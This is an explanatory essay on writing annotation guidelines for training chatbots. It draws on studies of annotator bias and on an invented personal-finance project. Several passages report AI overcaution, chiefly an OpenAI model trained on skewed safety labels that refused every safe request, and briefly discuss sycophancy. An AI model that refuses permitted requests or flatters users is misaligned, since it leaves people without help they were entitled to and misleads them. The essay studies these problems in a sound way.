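DeepMind took a different approach with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided "helpful, correct and harmless" into 23 rules. Each rule is short and makes sense on its own. An annotator received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, then reported whether it had. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several replies.

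Three of the rules concern professional advice. Sparrow may not offer medical advice and should suggest a doctor, and it may not give specific legal advice and should suggest a lawyer. It may not offer financial advice, though it may answer general questions about investment. The financial rule doesn't mention a referral, even though a legal expert helped the researchers word all three. An annotator in the finance project using the financial rule would not know whether "consult an adviser" was required, welcome or irrelevant.

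The researchers tested whether narrow rules work better than a broad one. They collected 1,078 conversations in which annotators tried to make an earlier version of the chatbot break a rule. About half the conversations targeted a specific rule, and the rest targeted a general one, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". Other annotators then judged the conversations against all the rules, with two people for each rule.

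Agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. The 95% confidence intervals (0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46) don't overlap. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the first figure combines the answers to many questions and the second rests on one, but it still supports the idea that people agree more on narrow questions.

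Specific rules also drew attention to problems that annotators would otherwise forget. Annotators who worked from the general rule were less likely to elicit financial advice than those assigned the rule about financial advice, even though they saw the specific rules as examples. But the general rule led to at least 19 conversations with harms that none of the specific rules covered, so a project has reason to keep one general rule to find out which specific rules to add.

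Unlike InstructGPT's overall rankings, separate judgements also let the developer change the relative weights of the rules later and keep using the existing labels.

Splitting criteria has drawbacks, however. Glaese and colleagues expected people to keep only a handful of rules in mind, so they limited each annotator to five per conversation. Even with narrowly worded rules, annotators still disagreed a lot about subtle offences such as microaggressions.

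Before starting, annotators completed five to ten tutorial tasks that the researchers had written, and after each one they saw the correct answer and an explanation. The researchers also added items with obvious answers, and kept data only from people who got at least 75% of them right. When annotators had to judge replies as a whole, they still picked the same best reply out of three only 67% of the time.

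### Ties, skipped items, checks and questions

If annotators can't mark a tie, they have to choose between equally good answers on some other ground, which may be only length or tone. InstructGPT's annotators could mark ties freely, and OpenAI left the tied pairs out of the reward model's training. A tie should mean that two answers are equally good, so the guidelines need a separate option to skip answers the annotator can't understand, with no loss of pay. Sparrow's annotators could skip, without penalty, any task that distressed them.

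Guidelines also have to distinguish between checking that a claim is supported and checking that it is true. An instruction to "check the facts" could mean either, and checking that a claim is true takes much longer. Glaese and colleagues found that annotators often lacked the knowledge to judge Sparrow's claims, so the researchers showed them the search result beside the reply and asked whether the reply was plausible and supported by that evidence. To measure how often replies were actually correct, some of the researchers checked 200 conversations themselves, using outside sources and a scale that included "unsure".

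In 2026, 404 Media obtained guides that OpenAI's contractors use. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. They read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique several replies. The summary can reveal that an annotator has misunderstood the request, which a rating alone would not show. In some cases, annotators also see an overview of what the person has used ChatGPT for, so they have to guess less about the user.

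One of the guides says an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. Unless the guide explains elsewhere how much warmth is appropriate, annotators have to decide for themselves. The guide is more definite about which tasks to escalate, namely those that contain personal information or raise potential safety concerns.

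*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) also describes a second document, for contractors who review other contractors' work. It bans AI tools, including Grammarly and AI translation. The Grammarly example matters because many people think of it as a spellchecker and would not expect a ban on AI to cover it.

Cox reports that contractors often post an example in Slack channels and ask each other whether AI wrote it. Colleagues answer quickly, but a wrong answer can spread one person's misreading to everyone. Guidelines should therefore name someone who knows what the developer wants, state how soon that person will reply, and let annotators move on while they wait.

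It also helps to record which rule decided each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes this because most annotation methods lose the connection between the rules and the items. With that record, the lead of the finance project could have seen at once which line led annotators to choose "consult an adviser" each time.

### Rewriting "Choose the better answer"

Suppose the lead of the invented finance project learns that annotators take "responsible" to mean "cautious", and replaces the line with "Choose the better answer." This removes the misleading word but leaves annotators with no criterion. Three invented pairs show the result.

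1. A user asks whether to pay off a credit card at 22% interest or build up savings first. Both answers recommend a small reserve and then the card. Answer B also ends with "consult an adviser".
2. A user owes $3,000 at 18% a year, pays $150 a month and asks when the debt will be gone. Answer A says 20 months and adds a friendly budget plan. Answer B says 24 months, with about $593 in interest, and nothing else.
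3. The tax authority accuses a user of leaving out two years of freelance income. The user disputes this and asks how to reply. Answer A is a polished letter, ready to send. Answer B explains the accusation, tells the user to note the deadline and collect records, and recommends seeing a tax adviser before replying.

In the first pair, cautious annotators choose B and those who like brevity choose A. In the second, anyone who doesn't do the calculation will probably choose A, which divides 3,000 by 150 and leaves out the interest. In the third, A looks more helpful because it finishes the job, but the lead wants a referral in this situation.

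The lead then writes a longer guideline:

> 1. Your choices will train a chatbot that answers questions about personal finance. Apply these rules even where your own taste differs.
> 2. Imagine an adult in the United States with no financial training, who will read one answer and act on it.
> 3. Accuracy comes first. An answer loses if it contains an error that could change what the user does or pays. If both contain such an error, choose the one whose error would cost the user less.
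> 4. If the user faces a dispute with the tax authority, a lawsuit or bankruptcy, prefer the answer that names the right kind of professional and explains what to do before the appointment.
> 5. If rules 3 and 4 don't decide, prefer the answer that makes it clearer what to do next and why. Ignore length and friendliness.
> 6. If the answers are still equal, rule 4 doesn't apply, and only one answer advises consulting a professional, mark the other "slightly better".
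> 7. If the answers are still equal, mark a tie.
> 8. Check every figure and legal rule that the recommendation depends on. Use a calculator and government websites, not AI tools. If five minutes are not enough, skip the item and note what you couldn't check.
> 9. Skip and report items that contain personal details. Skip any item that distresses you. We pay for skipped items.
> 10. If a rule is unclear or its result looks wrong, post the item in the questions channel and move on. The project lead will reply within one working day and add the answer here.
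> 11. Record the number of the rule that decided your choice.

The first pair now goes to A under rule 6, because the question doesn't call for an adviser and the answers are otherwise the same. The second goes to B under rule 3, and the check in rule 8 reveals the error. The third goes to B under rule 4, assuming neither answer contains a serious mistake.

Another developer could reasonably choose differently. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule to "Provide information without giving regulated advice", and the lead of a project under that rule might want referrals more often. Rule 4 also doesn't cover questions about a divorce or a dead parent's debts, so the lead will have to extend it the first time a user asks one.

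Rule 6 could create a much larger penalty than the slight one the lead intended. Suppose annotators follow it faithfully and reject the answer with the referral in 95% of otherwise equal pairs. By the formula for paired comparisons, this rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94, which is roughly seven times the bonus that the phrase gained from the original misreading. The penalty is so large because the rate measures how consistently annotators apply the rule, not how much they think it matters. To keep the penalty slight, the developer would have to use the "slightly better" mark in training instead of reducing it to a win or a loss. If the aim is only to stop rewarding the phrase, counting such pairs as ties would be safer.

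The reward model must also learn that a referral is good in a tax dispute but unnecessary for a credit card question. If very few of the questions involve disputes, it may learn to score referrals low in general. The lead therefore has to give the annotators enough questions to which rule 4 applies.

### Long rulebooks and differences of opinion

One objection to detailed guidelines is that nobody will read them. Willison quotes a Reuters report on Meta's chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors. Annotators cannot keep that much in mind while they compare two answers, and those paid by the item lose money when they stop to look things up.

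The hate speech experiment gives a partial answer. Annotators had to click a link to see the detailed guidelines, but agreement still rose from about 73% to 94%, which is hard to explain unless most of them read at least the important parts. However, they earned at least £16 an hour and answered only one yes-or-no question about each post. Röttger and colleagues warn that long guidelines may require extra training, enough time for each item and a well-designed interface.

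Sparrow suggests a better way to handle length, which is to show annotators only the rules they need for each task. In the finance project, the software could display rule 4 only with questions about disputes and keep the growing list of answered questions on a separate, searchable page. The developer would have to do the extra work of sorting the questions first, and a sorting mistake would hide the rule from every annotator who needed it.

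The second objection is that a single rule suppresses real differences of opinion. Prescriptive guidelines do this deliberately, and Röttger and colleagues concede that whoever chooses the rule can disregard minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the choice. Vague guidelines don't protect those views either, because the developer can't tell whether annotators disagree in opinion or have misunderstood the instructions. Majority votes also discard the minority's labels.

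Written rules at least give outsiders a text to criticise, which they would lack if a company left the same decisions to each contractor's judgement. Willison found parts of Meta's rules appalling, since they had allowed "sensual" chats with children and false medical information. But Willison also argued that such documents are among the best sources on how these systems should behave, and that companies should be more open about them.

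The objection is strongest where users reasonably differ, as they do over how warm a chatbot should sound. The finance project could add a separate question asking which tone each annotator personally prefers, and keep every answer rather than only the majority's. Forty annotators can't represent millions of users, but their answers would show whether opinion is divided before the lead imposes one tone on everybody.

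## How annotators fill gaps in the guidelines

No guideline covers every case, and annotators usually still have to make a choice when they reach a case that isn't covered. They then rely on their own sense of what is proper, on whatever they can check fastest, or on a guess at what the client wants. Often many of them fill the gap in the same way, which makes the resulting errors systematic.

Here is another invented pair from the finance project, from when the guidelines still said only "Prefer the more responsible answer." A user who doesn't mention a country asks what kind of mortgage to get. Answer A recommends a thirty-year fixed rate, in 300 words under neat headings, and ends with a warning about debt. Answer B says in 80 words that the choice depends on the country and on how large a rise in payments the user could bear. Most of the annotators are American, and A sounds like common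 sense to them because the thirty-year fixed rate is the usual American mortgage. Annotators short of time choose A because it looks thorough. Others choose it because they suppose a company worried about complaints would want the warning. But the user may live in Australia, where lenders don't normally offer such loans.

Annotators like these share norms because the project recruited them in one country. They share shortcuts because the same things are quick for everyone to check. OpenAI's annotators in 2019, for example, could quickly check whether sentences had been copied. Annotators also use the same few clues to guess what the client wants. These guesses are the hardest to document, because labels don't record whom an annotator was trying to please.

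### Safety labels at OpenAI

OpenAI had a real case much like the mortgage question. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which annotators ranked replies to requests related to self-harm. Some favoured replies with the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. The paper doesn't report how many annotators did this or whether a model learned the same preference.

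Mu and colleagues warn that annotators with underspecified instructions may rely on personal biases, which may make the model overcautious or judgmental. Their best-documented example is a model that refused far too much, but the gap in the instructions in that case was not about how to judge a reply.

The annotators in this case had labelled similar safety prompts for several months. For each prompt, they collected four replies from a model and scored them from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. A perfect refusal of a dangerous request scored 7, a long-winded refusal scored less, and a reply with forbidden content got 1. Other prompts touched on a sensitive subject but were harmless, and the model was supposed to help with those. The instructions called for diverse replies but didn't specify how many of the harmless prompts should have a refusal among their four replies as a bad example.

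Annotators had to guess what "diverse" meant, and they included a refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals marked good as marked bad. The model trained on these data refused every safe request in the evaluation set, although the safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons used to train its reward model.

The mistake was in which replies the annotators had collected, so a reviewer who checked their scores one by one would have found nothing wrong. The researchers noticed the mistake only after training the model. They then added a refusal to the replies for each harmless prompt, trained again, and gave the annotators concrete examples of diversity.

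In a human evaluation, the repaired model still refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 2% for a model trained without the safety data. The repaired model gave no unsafe answers, while the other model gave unsafe answers to about 6% of prompts. It is unknown how much of the remaining overcaution came from the instructions, because no second group of annotators worked from better instructions.

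### Whose norms fill the gap

The hotline case suggests that an annotator's background matters when the guidelines don't cover a case. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, tested whether the influence of background depends on the guideline. They took 600 sentences from web texts about cloning and the minimum wage, and asked 1,013 Americans which sentences contained a claim or an argument. The annotators were liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men, in nearly equal numbers. Each person labelled about ten sentences using one of four guidelines, assigned at random. Every sentence received 16 labels, one from each group under each guideline.

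The researchers adapted the guidelines from four earlier projects:

- Guideline 1 asked for opinionated claims, whatever their bearing on the topic.
- Guideline 2 asked for statements that clearly supported or contested the topic.
- Guideline 3 also required evidence or reasoning.
- Guideline 4 was stricter still and required evidence.

Under guideline 1, the annotators' politics, gender and age made no significant difference to the labels. Under the other three, politics and gender made a significant difference, and age did too under guidelines 3 and 4. Conservative men marked more sentences as arguments than anyone else.

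In this experiment, the differences came from the guidelines with more requirements, although one might expect those to leave less room for personal views. A plausible reason is that these guidelines asked annotators to relate each sentence to a disputed topic, and people's politics affect what they accept as support for a higher minimum wage. The experiment can't confirm this, since the guidelines differed in several ways at once. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues doubt that the number of requirements explains the whole pattern.

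Guideline 1 was the only one of the four under which background made no significant difference, but agreement between the groups was low. Because no group's labels leaned in one direction, the disagreement looks like random error, although all four groups could still have misread the guideline in the same way, which this design would not reveal. A project lead who looked only at agreement might have rejected Guideline 1.

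The researchers also trained small language models on each group's labels for one topic and tested them on the other topic. They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed arguments and false alarms. Under guideline 1, scores stayed between 0.63 and 0.72 whichever group supplied the labels. Under guideline 2, models trained on conservative women's labels scored 0.36 to 0.39, and those trained on conservative men's labels scored 0.72 to 0.79. The choice of annotators therefore mattered far more under guideline 2 than under guideline 1. The higher scores don't show that the men's labels were better, because a model that marks many sentences as arguments will miss few of them.

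### The arrangement of the questions

Two groups of annotators can also read the same definitions but label differently because their forms differ. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) gave 917 annotators the same tutorial on hate speech and offensive language. Together, the annotators labelled 3,000 Twitter posts under each of five arrangements of the same two questions.

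| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen, tick what applies | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per post, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per post, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All posts for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All posts for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

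The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It also required the least work, and survey researchers have long known that people tend to settle for a good-enough answer, which they call satisficing. When annotators went through all their posts twice, they gave fewer positive labels for whichever category came second, which Kern and colleagues suspect was due to tiredness. The highest number of posts labelled hateful was a quarter above the lowest, although the definition of hate speech was the same.

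The effect on models was smaller. The model trained on the single-screen labels recognised offensive language with 77.2% accuracy (averaged over offensive and inoffensive posts), compared with 79.2 to 80.2% for the others. For hate speech, all five models scored between 68.1% and 70.4%. Models did no better on test labels from their own arrangement than on labels from the others, so they had not simply learned the labelling habits that arrangement encouraged.

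Survey researchers have also found that wording and order affect responses to questions of opinion more than responses to questions of fact. The lead of the finance project should therefore expect these effects to be larger for "Which answer is better?" than for "Does the answer include the interest?" If the form asks both, the lead could reverse their order for half the annotators and check whether the two groups' choices differ.

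### Length, formatting and a confident tone

Some preferences appear in many groups of annotators, although nobody asked for them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) was an early demonstration. One group of annotators marked specific errors in 900 texts, most of them written by models of the time, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less, perhaps because they take effort to find.

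The researchers then had models answer in either an authoritative or a hesitant tone, and carefully checked a sample for errors themselves. Paid annotators generally missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness ratings (a correlation of 0.68), but good answers may sound more assured, so the correlation alone doesn't show that tone swayed the annotators. The missed errors are better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone of those answers.

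Those models are long obsolete, but later analyses find similar preferences. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers by 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. The participants had first stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness. Of the twelve features the study measured, length had the strongest link with the ratings, although nobody had asked participants about it. Among answers to the same prompt, with other features held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher. The corresponding increase was 3.7 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings, while refusal language was associated with a rating 2.1 points lower. Phrases expressing caution made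 almost no difference.

People also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. They may often have been right, since half the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, and a few more sentences could easily have added something useful.

Experts have the same leanings, but weaker ones. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 comparisons that two experts, two other annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had each labelled. Where a second model judged one answer wordier, the results imply that experts chose that answer at least 65% of the time, the other annotators at least 68%, and GPT-4 Turbo at least 69%. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing answers from two models, most strongly preferred structured formatting and wordiness. They favoured confident statements about as strongly as factually correct ones.

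In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning on that site by 19 percentage points, after controlling for length. In Community Alignment, another dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points, though about 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

People seem to like a confident tone when they want advice but distrust it in political arguments. In a dataset from Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points. On Reddit, definitive answers gained 8. But in PRISM, where many conversations concerned topics such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions lost 8 points, and those that declined to give an opinion lost 14.

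Other analyses report smaller figures. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and that no single feature distinguished the two. This is compatible with the other results because a weak preference can still be widely shared.

A preference for length is harder to classify as a mistake. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared outputs designed to differ in quality, and the better ones were usually longer. The researchers rewrote the worse output in 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for the better output, but they warn against calling all of this bias, because longer outputs may really be better. When Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated features such as length, jargon and vagueness while keeping the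 rest of an answer similar, people on average mildly disliked the result. So annotators probably favor longer answers because they treat length as a sign of substance, which it often is, and not because they like padding.

### Which preferences a clearer rule can change

A rule works best when annotators can tell, while they label, whether they are following it. Annotators who favoured the American hotline number had probably not thought of users elsewhere. One sentence in the guidelines would address this: "The user may live in any country, so prefer replies that help them find a local service." The instruction about diverse replies also needed only a short addition, such as "Include one refusal for every harmless prompt."

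Length and formatting are also visible, so rules about them have a good chance of working, as OpenAI's project on book summaries suggested. In PRISM, participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, but their stated priorities among the general qualities did not predict that weight. These participants were expressing their own tastes, so instructions may not have the same effect, but the finding suggests that "Ignore sentences that don't help the user decide" will achieve more than a reminder to value quality. Even "Put accuracy first" could backfire if annotators take length as a sign of accuracy.

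A rule to prefer the shorter answer would overcorrect for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Bu and colleagues (2025) on two ways of correcting for length in training. Both made reward models worse at predicting people's choices and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. According to the paper, suppressing length can also push a model towards flattery or displays of confidence. These corrections changed the training, not the guidelines, but annotators who followed such a rule would put much the same penalty into the data.

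The influence of a confident tone is harder to remove, because an annotator who believes a false statement doesn't realise they are breaking a rule. Hosking and colleagues explicitly told annotators to judge facts in absolute terms and, as a check, included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Annotators reported more factual errors in these answers, even though an irrelevant answer isn't necessarily false. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression first and let it influence their judgement of each fault. They expect precise instructions, several examples and knowledgeable annotators to help only partly.

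Making facts easier to check may help more than adding another warning. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labelled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help. Adding guidelines and a list of desired qualities improved the resulting reward model by 1.1 points. The full procedure, which also gave annotators search engines and advanced language models, improved it by 3.2 points. The first gain is not far above the differences between the sets that the researchers had measured beforehand, which were as large as 0.6 points. The experiment doesn't show how much of the second gain came from the search engines and how much from the language models. Annotators who consult a model may also adopt its preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured wordy answers more than people do.

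Flattery may also be difficult to address in guidelines. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that sycophancy reflects human tendencies that developers often don't think to cover in the criteria for annotators, whereas wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and correct in training. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment chose the flattering answer only about half the time, but they were judging replies to opinions that the researchers had generated. People may find praise for their own opinions more persuasive.

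Lambert raises the possibility of having one person write the prompt and another compare the replies. This would be easy to arrange for single questions, as in the finance project, but impractical for longer conversations, because the writer has to see a reply, and usually choose one, before continuing.

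## What examples and walk-throughs teach, and how they narrow the data

Annotators told to "Ignore length and friendliness" still have to work out how the rule applies to two real answers, so project leads add examples. The most thorough kind is the walk-through, which shows each step of the reasoning from an item to its correct label. Good examples can prevent mistakes that longer rules don't. But annotators may copy parts of an example that the lead never meant to teach, such as its length or its opening words. When everyone reads the same example, many copy the same parts.

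### Pictures helped where longer text did not

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested three kinds of instructions on 864 annotators who outlined surgical instruments in video frames of keyhole operations. Each annotator worked from one set of instructions. Of the annotators, 156 were employees of four annotation companies and 708 were freelancers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They outlined each of 234 frames 60 times, producing 14,040 annotated images.

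| Instructions | Slides | Words | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | Short definitions and the most common cases |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | Uncommon cases and counterexamples as well, all in words |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | Marked-up pictures as well, including rare cases |

The researchers counted a severe error when an annotator's outline didn't overlap the instrument at all. The extended text made no significant difference to these errors. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times the odds with minimal text (the 95% range was 0.28 to 0.50). If one image in five had a severe error with minimal text, about one in twelve would have one with pictures.

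Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor light or crossing instruments. Once annotators had found an instrument, the example pictures made no significant difference to how well they outlined it, so the pictures seem to have mainly taught people what to look for.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pictures, because the version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text. But lengthening the text from 168 words to 446 hadn't helped, so the extra words probably weren't the main cause. The study also used only one set of images, and a company that had employed Rädsch sponsored the annotations.

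A later study, *Quality Assured* (2024), compared spending on better instructions with paying annotation companies to check their own work. When annotators had detailed instructions, these checks made no difference to typical accuracy at two of the four companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Instructions with pictures helped far more than the checks did.

These results carry over to text only in part. The extended text described the difficult cases without effect, while pictures let annotators see them. Likewise, in a project on chatbot answers, quoting a real pair of answers in full would probably help annotators more than remarking that "some answers contain calculation errors". But experts can draw the outline of a surgical instrument, whereas the better of two answers often depends on the developer's priorities, which annotators can't see in the pair unless someone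 explains the choice.

### Worked examples for tasks with words

Education researchers have long found that beginners learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems themselves. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, tested this on freelancers who answered questions that took several web searches and wrote down how they had searched. Each freelancer received one of four kinds of training, or none, before answering five test questions.

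| Training | Correct answers | Finished all tasks | Pay for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% | $0 |
| Solving two extra questions | 54% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Solving two, then seeing an expert's solution to each | 51% | 19% | $2.44 |
| Reading an expert's solutions to two questions | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking other workers' solutions to two questions | 55% | 29% | $1.00 |

Reading expert solutions was the cheapest training and produced the most correct answers. Its advantage over no training was statistically significant, but its advantage over checking other workers' solutions was not. Many more people dropped out of the groups that had to solve extra questions. If the less committed people left, those who remained in these groups were unusually diligent, so the table may understate the benefit of reading examples.

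People who tried a question first and then saw the expert's solution did surprisingly poorly. Doroudi and colleagues suspect that these workers looked only for their own mistake and didn't study the rest of the solution. They were the least likely to repeat one common error, stopping at an intermediate answer, but they seem to have learned few new ways to search.

Examples helped less when the task was to judge text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people whether a passage was written by a person or by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Untrained people were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy was 52% with extra instructions, 53% with practice on pairs of passages, and 55% with three practice passages and explained answers. Only the last result was significantly better than no training, and the gain wasn't significant for stories,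 news articles or recipes separately.

The practice passages did change what people looked at. In samples of their explanations, the share of reasons about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. An example can therefore direct attention to the right features even if annotators still can't judge them well. In the finance project, a walk-through might lead an annotator to check the interest on a loan, but it won't help much if the annotator can't do the calculation.

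The two expert solutions shown to freelancers in the search experiment were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long. Although the freelancers had read that they weren't expected to be so thorough, they wrote an average of 625 characters per question, compared with 492 in the untrained group. Some of the difference may reflect more careful searching, but the researchers think the long examples encouraged people to write more.

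### When writers copy the wording

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of copying, which they call instruction bias. They examined 14 datasets that researchers had built to test language models, mostly by paying people to write questions. For each dataset, they identified the most common word pattern in the instruction examples and searched for it in the collected items. On average, the pattern appeared in about 73% of the examples and about 61% of the items.

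The MC-Taco dataset includes questions about how long events last. All three examples for these questions began with "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions, although writers could also have asked for "the duration" of an event.

The averages overstate the copying, because some of the patterns are ordinary English that writers would often use without an example. In the MultiRC dataset, the pattern is "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did". It occurs in only 14% of the examples (one out of seven) but in about 40% of the questions.

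For two of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students in language processing write questions from the original instructions, with and without the examples.

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about duration that use "how long" | 38% | 68% |
| Questions about who or what a text refers to that use "what is the name" | 8% | 32% |
| Different patterns, duration | 10 | 4 |
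| Different patterns, reference | 9 | 5 |

"How long" would have been common without the examples, but they nearly doubled its share. Ten students are too few for precise estimates, though both tasks gave results in the same direction. This experiment is better evidence than the 14 averages because the researchers varied whether people saw examples.

Even a single word can spread from the guidelines into the data. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, examined a dataset for which trained workers played a digital assistant and asked people about their taste in films. Of the 324 words in the workers' guidelines, 20 were forms of "like". The workers used "like" in their opening turn in 72% of the conversations. When they did, 58% of the users also used it in their first reply.

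Most people would use "like" in a conversation about films anyway, so the researchers also ran a small experiment. They asked 120 people about a film they supposedly "liked", "loved" or "preferred", with 40 answers for each verb. People were clearly more likely to use the verb they had just read. The experiment supports the claim that the question's wording influences the user's reply, but it didn't test whether the guidelines had shaped the question.

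The order of the instructions mattered less. In another dataset, workers booked cinema tickets under one of two guidelines that listed the film, the city and the cinema in opposite orders. The film came before the city in 75% of conversations when the guidelines listed the film first, and in 57% when they listed the city first. For the other two pairs, the order made almost no difference. The city came before the cinema about nine times in ten under both guidelines, presumably because people naturally choose a city first. Order seems to matter mainly where annotators have no strong habit.

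### What the copying costs a model

A model may learn the pattern in the examples without learning the task. To test this, Parmar and colleagues trained models only on items that contained the pattern, then compared their scores on test items with and without it. On items without the pattern, the average score was 24.5% lower for the smaller ("base") models and 8.3% lower for the large ones.

The two averages aren't directly comparable, because only the one for base models includes DROP, a dataset about numbers in texts. Scores on DROP fell by 58%, and without it the average fall for base models is about 16%. With BART, a second family of models, the large version's score fell by 22%, little better than the base version's 28%.

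Real projects would train on all the data they collected. When the researchers did that, the gaps shrank to 7.1% for the base models and 2.6% for the large ones. The remaining gaps may be partly due to items outside the pattern being harder.

Hansen and Søgaard measured the effect of "like" on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, by testing how well it recognised sentences that express a preference. Replacing "like" with "love" in the test sentences barely lowered its score, from 79.1 to 78.8. Replacing it with "am out of this world passionate about", a phrase few people use, lowered the score to 73.8. On Reddit posts, the score was 65.9, a loss of 13.2 points. The researchers then replaced a fifth of the uses of "like" in the training data and retrained the model, which recovered only 1.6 of those points. Because they replaced only a fifth, the word may account for somewhat more than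 1.6 points, but most of the loss probably came from other differences between spoken conversations and forum posts.

All of these models are tiny and obsolete by current standards, and they learned narrow tasks from a single dataset. A current chatbot is trained on so much varied text before this stage that an unusual opening is unlikely to stop it from understanding a question. Its writing is more likely to suffer, because if most of the answers in its instruction data have the same structure, it learns to use that structure too.

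Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with and without examples on people who write answers for current chatbots. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) warns in passing that the structure of guidelines can bias annotators. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a related study in which stories by writers who received ideas from a language model were rated more creative individually but were more alike as a set. If examples affect annotators in the same way, a reviewer who reads one answer at a time will see the improvement but miss the loss of variety.

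### Why comparisons suffer less than writing

An annotator who compares two answers only chooses A, B or a tie, so the wording of an example can't be copied into the data. The annotator can still apply the example's reason for the choice, which is what the lead wanted to teach. The lead also usually considers one label correct, so it's good if an example makes annotators' choices more alike.

An annotator who writes an answer can copy anything in the example, from the greeting to the number of paragraphs. Most questions have many good answers, and when everyone follows the same example, the project loses the other good answers. The risk is at least as great when annotators invent the users' questions, since that is close to what Parmar and colleagues studied. Several hundred people invented questions on Katya's first project for Mercor.

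*Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection* (2017) describes a controlled test of this trade-off. Freelancers saw different examples of how to rewrite a sentence without changing its meaning, then rewrote sentences themselves. The researchers collected 200 rewritten sentences under each condition and checked by hand whether each one kept the original meaning. They also measured how far the wording departed from the original, on a scale from 0 (every word sequence came from the original) to 100 (none did).

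| Examples shown | Correct meaning | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 63 |
| Two that only replace words | 90% | 55 |
| One that replaces words, one that changes the sentence structure | 89% | 58 |
| Two that change both words and structure | 74% | 68 |

Writers copied the kind of change they had seen. Replacing a word or two is unlikely to change a sentence's meaning, so the cautious examples led to sentences that were more often correct but less varied. The difference between no examples and the bolder examples may be chance, but the difference between the bolder and the cautious examples is too large for that. Paying a bonus for sentences that nobody else had written made no substantial difference.

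Annotators can also infer a wrong rule from a set of comparisons. In the finance project, the shorter answer won in both the credit card pair and the repayment pair. Suppose the lead adds four more examples and the shorter answer wins in those too. If length had nothing to do with the choice, and either answer was equally likely to be the shorter one, the shorter answer would win all six only once in 64 times (0.5⁶). An attentive annotator could reasonably conclude that shorter answers are better, even if the guidelines say to ignore length.

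The choice of topics has a similar effect. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that annotators may treat a label as more important just because the instructions define it in more detail. If every example in the finance project involved a calculation error, annotators would look for calculation errors and might overlook a missing referral in a tax dispute.

### A walk-through from the finance project

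This invented walk-through uses the project's written rules. Rule 3 puts accuracy first, and rule 8 requires annotators to check the figures.

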